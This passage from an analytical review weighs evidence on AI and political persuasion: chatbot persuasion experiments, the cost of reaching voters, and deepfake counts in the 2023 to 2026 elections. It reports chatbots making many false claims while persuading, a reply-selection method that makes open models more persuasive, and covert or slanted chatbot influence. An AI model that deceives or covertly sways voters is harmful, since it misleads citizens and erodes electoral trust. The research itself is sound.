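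So the operators produced more articles without losing persuasiveness. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, but AI is the most likely explanation. Real partisan outlets wrote the "before" articles, which makes it more impressive that the AI versions were as persuasive. It also means the site could already publish thousands of persuasive articles by copying and pasting.

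The study measured production and persuasiveness but not readership. The rewritten articles probably served mainly as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, most of them about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. That story needed a plausible-looking website and influential people willing to share it, and it is unclear how much the extra articles helped.

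### How far chatbots move people

The best experimental evidence for the pessimists comes from conversations between people and chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers told the models which side to argue and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

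After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants had moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side. This is a change in the average rating, such as from 45 to about 54, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how the chatbot argues.

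Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which fits the earlier doubts about microtargeting. Facts, or apparent facts, mattered more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of those facts were wrong. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the most persuasive version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

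But the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Someone who only wants to win an argument may therefore produce a lot of misinformation without meaning to.

Building a persuasive chatbot wouldn't require a leading company's model. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 points, roughly the level of an older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models wouldn't stop anyone from using this method on an open model.

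Attitudes to candidates are harder to move than opinions on particular policies. In a study published in *Nature*, Lin, Rand and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The team ran similar trials in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, across this research and the British experiments, opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases.

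In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), newer AI systems were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. To support their claim that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory, Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

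### The cost of a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept the skeptics' objection that researchers paid people to have these conversations, and they describe getting people to sustain them outside a survey as a "critical bottleneck". Their participants talked for an average of seven turns when two would have earned the fee, so the conversations can't have been very tedious, but these people had already decided to spend time on a survey.

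Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. In two experiments with 10,417 Americans, a chatbot was about as persuasive as videos made by humans, including real campaign ads. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a video of a teacher raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

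The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. With a lasting effect of 5 points, it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person, at a cost of about $74. Paying people to talk made this cheaper. A YouTube ad costs about five cents per view, but it works less well on someone waiting for a different video than on a survey participant told to pay attention. Chen and colleagues assumed an ad keeps only 1 percent of its effect in the real world, which gives $100 per persuaded voter.

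| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad, keeping 1% of its effect | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| YouTube ad, keeping 14% of its effect | $0.05 | 0.7 points | about $7 |

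The chatbot looks cheaper only because of that assumption. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked, and the median was 14 percent. At the median, the ad costs about a tenth as much as a chatbot advertised on Meta, as the last row of the table shows. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot keeps its full effect outside the survey, which they acknowledge may be too generous. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a policy, not someone who changed their vote.

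Scale is also a problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that if half of all American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would win over about 57,000 people. The skeptics' objection was strong in 2025, at least for a campaign that has to find its own audience.

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and nobody has to buy an ad to start these conversations. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans*, they can shift people's political views. Campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

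But a campaign doesn't control what ChatGPT tells people who ask it about immigration. To use that audience, it would have to influence the model indirectly, as the Pravda network seems to be trying to do, or persuade the company that runs it to cooperate. So the growth of chatbots removes the difficulty of reaching people mainly for the companies that own them, which already have the audience, and for any government that can put pressure on those companies.

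Even a chatbot's owner would face some resistance. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations about an economic misconception when participants had reason to think it was politically biased. A popular chatbot that campaigned openly might therefore lose some of its influence. A slight slant that users don't notice would be harder to resist, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. But their experiments tested only a single conversation, so they can't show what months of daily use would do.

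## What the elections of 2023 to 2026 showed

Experiments with paid participants can't show what AI does to a whole electorate. The first large real-world test came in 2024, when as many as two billion people were due to vote. That December, Nick Clegg (2024), then president of global affairs at Meta, concluded in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that the feared deepfakes and AI disinformation "did not materialize in a significant way". Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but most of the outside researchers who counted fakes agreed. By the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were spending heavily on AI-made advertising, and the 2024 figures had started to look dated.

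### What fact-checkers and WhatsApp users came across

Nobody can count all the misinformation in an election, so researchers count the items in existing collections. Most of the 2024 figures come from fact-checkers. Meta and the fact-checking company Logically Facts each published a figure. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, kept a database of viral falsehoods about the presidential race and summarized it in *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. In India, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard examined messages that had spread widely on WhatsApp, where fact-checkers see only what users send them.

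| What they counted | Share made with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation rated by Meta's fact-checkers, major 2024 elections | under 1% | Clegg |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% | Simon and Altay |
| Fact-checked content around Bangladesh's election | 1.9% (deepfakes) | Simon and Altay |
| 941 false claims about the 2024 US presidential race | 6% | News Literacy Project |
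| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% (fewer than two dozen) | Simon and Altay |

Meta's figure covers AI content on only some subjects. Clegg wrote that AI content "related to elections, politics and social topics" made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation. That total seems to include misinformation on every subject, including health scares and celebrity hoaxes. If a third of the total was political or social, AI could account for nearly 3 percent of that third. That share would still be small, but Simon and Altay omit the restriction to political and social topics when they repeat the figure.

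The News Literacy Project's 6 percent is the highest. An earlier post, *Track the trends*, put AI's share at 45 of 672 examples, or 7 percent. Six percent of the later total of 941 is about 56, so only about 11 of the 269 added examples involved AI, which shows no sign of a surge as election day approached. The most common technique in the database was what the project calls "sheer assertion", or stating something false without offering evidence. It appeared in 147 examples, well over twice as many as involved AI.

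Fact-checkers choose what to check, and nobody knows which way their choices bias the result. They may favor AI fakes because such fakes are new and interesting. They may also miss convincing ones, or check a false claim without realizing that AI wrote it. A thousand reworded comments making the same claim would lead to at most one fact-check.

The Indian study avoids some of these problems because it looked at private messages directly. But the people who let researchers see their messages may not be typical, and a reader usually can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a short text. The study also counted AI content in all viral messages, true or false, so its 1 percent isn't comparable with the other rows. Fact-checks may not reach the people who saw the falsehood. Garimella told the news site Context that 40 percent of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked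 many times, and that it kept spreading because WhatsApp has no real moderation.

The share may also be rising quickly. The British charity Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). It published just over 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or a little over 60 a month, so if October was a typical month, it suspected AI in about four in ten. Full Fact calls the comparison anecdotal, but it is still a good reason not to treat the 1 percent share as fixed.

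All these figures count items, regardless of how many people saw each one. Evidence on exposure is much scarcer. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), which summarizes reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that about one in 20 Britons recognized any of the most widely shared deepfakes of the UK election. The share who saw one was probably somewhat higher, because people forget what they scroll past.

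### Lists of known deepfakes

Another approach is to list every political deepfake that comes to light. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Its earlier study of more than 100 national elections since 2023 identified AI interference in just 19, according to the magazine Government Technology.

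In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case the WIRED AI Elections Project had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. They estimated that hiring a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor instead of using AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case. One supposed deepfake turned out to be a video with a hired actor.

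This argument is fairly convincing about the fakes on the list, most of which somebody would probably have made anyway. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the price of making a fake falls from a few hundred dollars to nearly nothing. A fake has to be newsworthy to get on such a list, so the list can miss fakes made by someone who relies on volume and doesn't need any single one to be newsworthy.

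Seventy-eight cases is also surprisingly few for a year of elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing, but a similar list that the German Marshall Fund began in September 2023 has only 133.

AI content that isn't deceptive can still be harmful or important. The 39 non-deceptive cases include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers by mistake. When Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study asked five AI models about the US election in February 2024, the answers were often inaccurate. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned as a cute AI-generated cartoon and won the presidency. Although it was obviously a cartoon, it may have helped him more than any deepfake on the list helped anyone.

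Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for a working paper also called *Generative Propaganda*, separate from the study of the Russian propaganda site. The interviewees included fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan, and political consultants and influencers in India. Most of the fact-checkers had expected deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian consultants often made their use of AI obvious because a hidden fake could lead to a court case or ruin their reputation. In Taiwan, fact-checkers and officials worried more about efforts to make particular narratives look more common than they were. Interviewees described AI rewording one message many times so that it seemed to come from different people. This resembles the fake consensus that researchers fear from AI swarms, and a list of viral deepfakes would not include it.

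Researchers also disagree about why there were so few successful fakes. Simon and Altay credit weak demand. PetaPixel's account puts more weight on quality, because AI images weren't good enough yet. *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*, a report from the London School of Economics, does find that AI-made visuals were on average less plausible than those falsified by other means. Better image generators should make a big difference if quality was the limit, but not if demand was. The 2024 counts can't settle which it was, because demand and quality were both low at the time. The LSE report adds that an AI image nobody believes can still help an anti-democratic movement by giving its members a shared style to rally around.

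### Two fakes close to a vote

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a fake recording went viral. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. The recording was hard to rebut because it came out during the pre-election moratorium, when politicians and the media are supposed to stop talking about the campaign. Šimečka's party lost to that of Robert Fico, the pro-Russian candidate. The Munich Security Conference later described the recording as perhaps the most concerning case of its kind.

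Some people called Slovakia's 2023 election the first that a deepfake had swung, because a fake audio recording spread before the vote. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay quote, think this misses the "public demand for Fico's message". Slovaks already distrusted their institutions, and many sympathized with Russia, which would explain both why the recording spread and why Fico won. This is a good explanation of Fico's popularity, but it doesn't show that the recording had no effect, since he could still have gained a few votes from it. To find out, someone would need to know how many voters heard the recording before they voted, how many believed it, and what those people would have done otherwise.

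The other famous case, a cruder one, came in January 2024, a few days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters got calls from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. "It's important you save your vote for the November election," it said, according to WBHM's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*. Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. By the end of 2024, the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A jury acquitted the consultant of the criminal charges in June 2025.

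Biden won the primary easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the robocall achieved much, because it worked only on people who believed the president had personally phoned to ask them not to vote. They also point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. Both points seem right, but neither is a measurement of the call's effect. This is one of the few cases where such a measurement might be possible, since American public records show who voted and phone records could show who got the call.

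### Would large effects have left traces?

With so little direct evidence, Simon and Altay rely on inference. They argue that if AI had swayed many voters in 2024, it would have left "clearer traces", such as results that differed from the polls or odd turnout patterns. The Turing Institute's study of 100 elections found no clear sign that candidates had done better or worse than polls predicted. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

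Polls can measure a deepfake's effect on voters only roughly. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share, and averages of many polls can still be off by a few points. Polls would probably reveal an overnight shift of ten percent of voters, but not a shift of one percent.

A gap between the polls and the election result can only reveal late surprises like the Slovak recording. If a voter believes a false story in August, the October polls already include that change of mind, and the result will match them. Months of steady persuasion or a slow loss of trust would therefore leave no such gap.

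Simon and Altay also argue, more convincingly, that too few people saw AI fakes for them to have changed many votes. Suppose one voter in 20 saw a viral deepfake, roughly the British figure, and one in 20 of those switched sides because of it. The second figure is a high estimate, given how little effect political advertising usually has. Together, these figures mean that 0.25 percent of voters switched, enough to change the gap between two candidates by half a percentage point. That would decide only a very close race, and no poll would detect it. The calculation covers only deepfakes that people remember, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from AI-written posts that readers thought ordinary people had written.

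The two major false stories in the last weeks of the 2024 US campaign were that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the federal government was mishandling hurricane relief. Bruce Schneier of Harvard told PolitiFact that AI drove neither. Politicians and their allies could spread such stories without it. Meta took down around 20 new covert influence operations that year and found that AI had given them only "incremental" gains in productivity. US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence work but not revolutionizing it.

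Some effects wouldn't show up in votes. PolitiFact quotes Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, as saying that they seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay cite, people who had seen deepfakes later rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them that the content was fake. The habit of dismissing real content as AI-generated also spread. For example, a real photograph showed second cousins of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, supporting Donald Trump, but accounts claimed that AI had generated it. Most counts of AI misinformation would leave out such false accusations because they contain no AI content.

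### The 2026 midterms

In the midterms, much of the AI content came from the campaigns themselves. Nieman Lab (November 2026), citing Poynter, reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* that the total was over 3,000 times that of 2024. About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The multiple is not very informative, because it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 promoting such ads in all of 2024. Either they had barely started or the earlier count missed a great deal. The $187 million figure is more useful, though it is small compared with the more than $15 billion spent on the whole 2024 US election cycle.

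This is money for promotion, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than anything fact-checkers counted in 2024. It also fits the skeptics' point that AI doesn't make advertising space cheaper. But the skeptics were mostly thinking of anonymous fabricators, whereas a party's campaign already has supporters who may trust what it shows them.

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11. More than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI. This figure does not measure how many videos deceived voters, because it combines two kinds of AI use. Some videos used AI in place of stock footage, and a generated shot of a wheat field would not mislead voters about anything important. Others were deepfakes, which voters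 would want to know about, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

The most detailed study of candidates' own material ends just before the midterms. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) identified 12,977 candidates for US office from 2023 to 2025 and collected the candidate websites, emails and posts on X they could find. Software detected AI in 7.6 percent of nearly 30,000 texts and 6.1 percent of about 105,000 images. AI use rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Challengers used about a quarter more AI than incumbents. Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI content used no less AI overall than candidates elsewhere.

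The image figure should be treated more cautiously than it is in the paper. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their detector, an OpenAI model, on 340 images, half of which had been labeled AI-made in an earlier study. Images labeled genuine but flagged by the detector made up 5.2 percent of the whole set, so it wrongly flagged about one in ten genuine images. At that rate it would flag about 10 percent of a collection containing no AI images, which is more than the 6.1 percent it flagged in the campaigns' material. It must wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary campaign photographs, but there is no way to tell how many of the flagged images were AI-made. It also missed about a third of the AI images in the test. The increase over time is more believable than the level, provided the detector's error rates stayed about the same.

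The researchers found that neither the candidate nor the platform had disclosed AI use for any of the 505 flagged images they examined on X. But any genuine photographs among them had no AI use to disclose. Most of the state laws also require a label only on "materially deceptive" content, so they don't cover a chatbot-written page about a candidate's views on road repairs.

Foreign operations also continued. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. This plan is more worrying than another anonymous website because a real outlet would supply the audience and trust that AI can't. But the figure is the operators' goal, and the damage would depend on how many editors accepted a story and how many people read it.

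The midterms are hard to compare with 2024. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025, so nobody can repeat its count there. The new figures mostly cover what campaigns made, paid for and labeled, and none measures what voters believed or whether anyone voted differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed the loss on a deepfake attack ad. The candidate may be right, but losing candidates often blame the other side's ads. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare voters who saw such an ad with similar voters who didn't, as they have done many times for ordinary political advertising.
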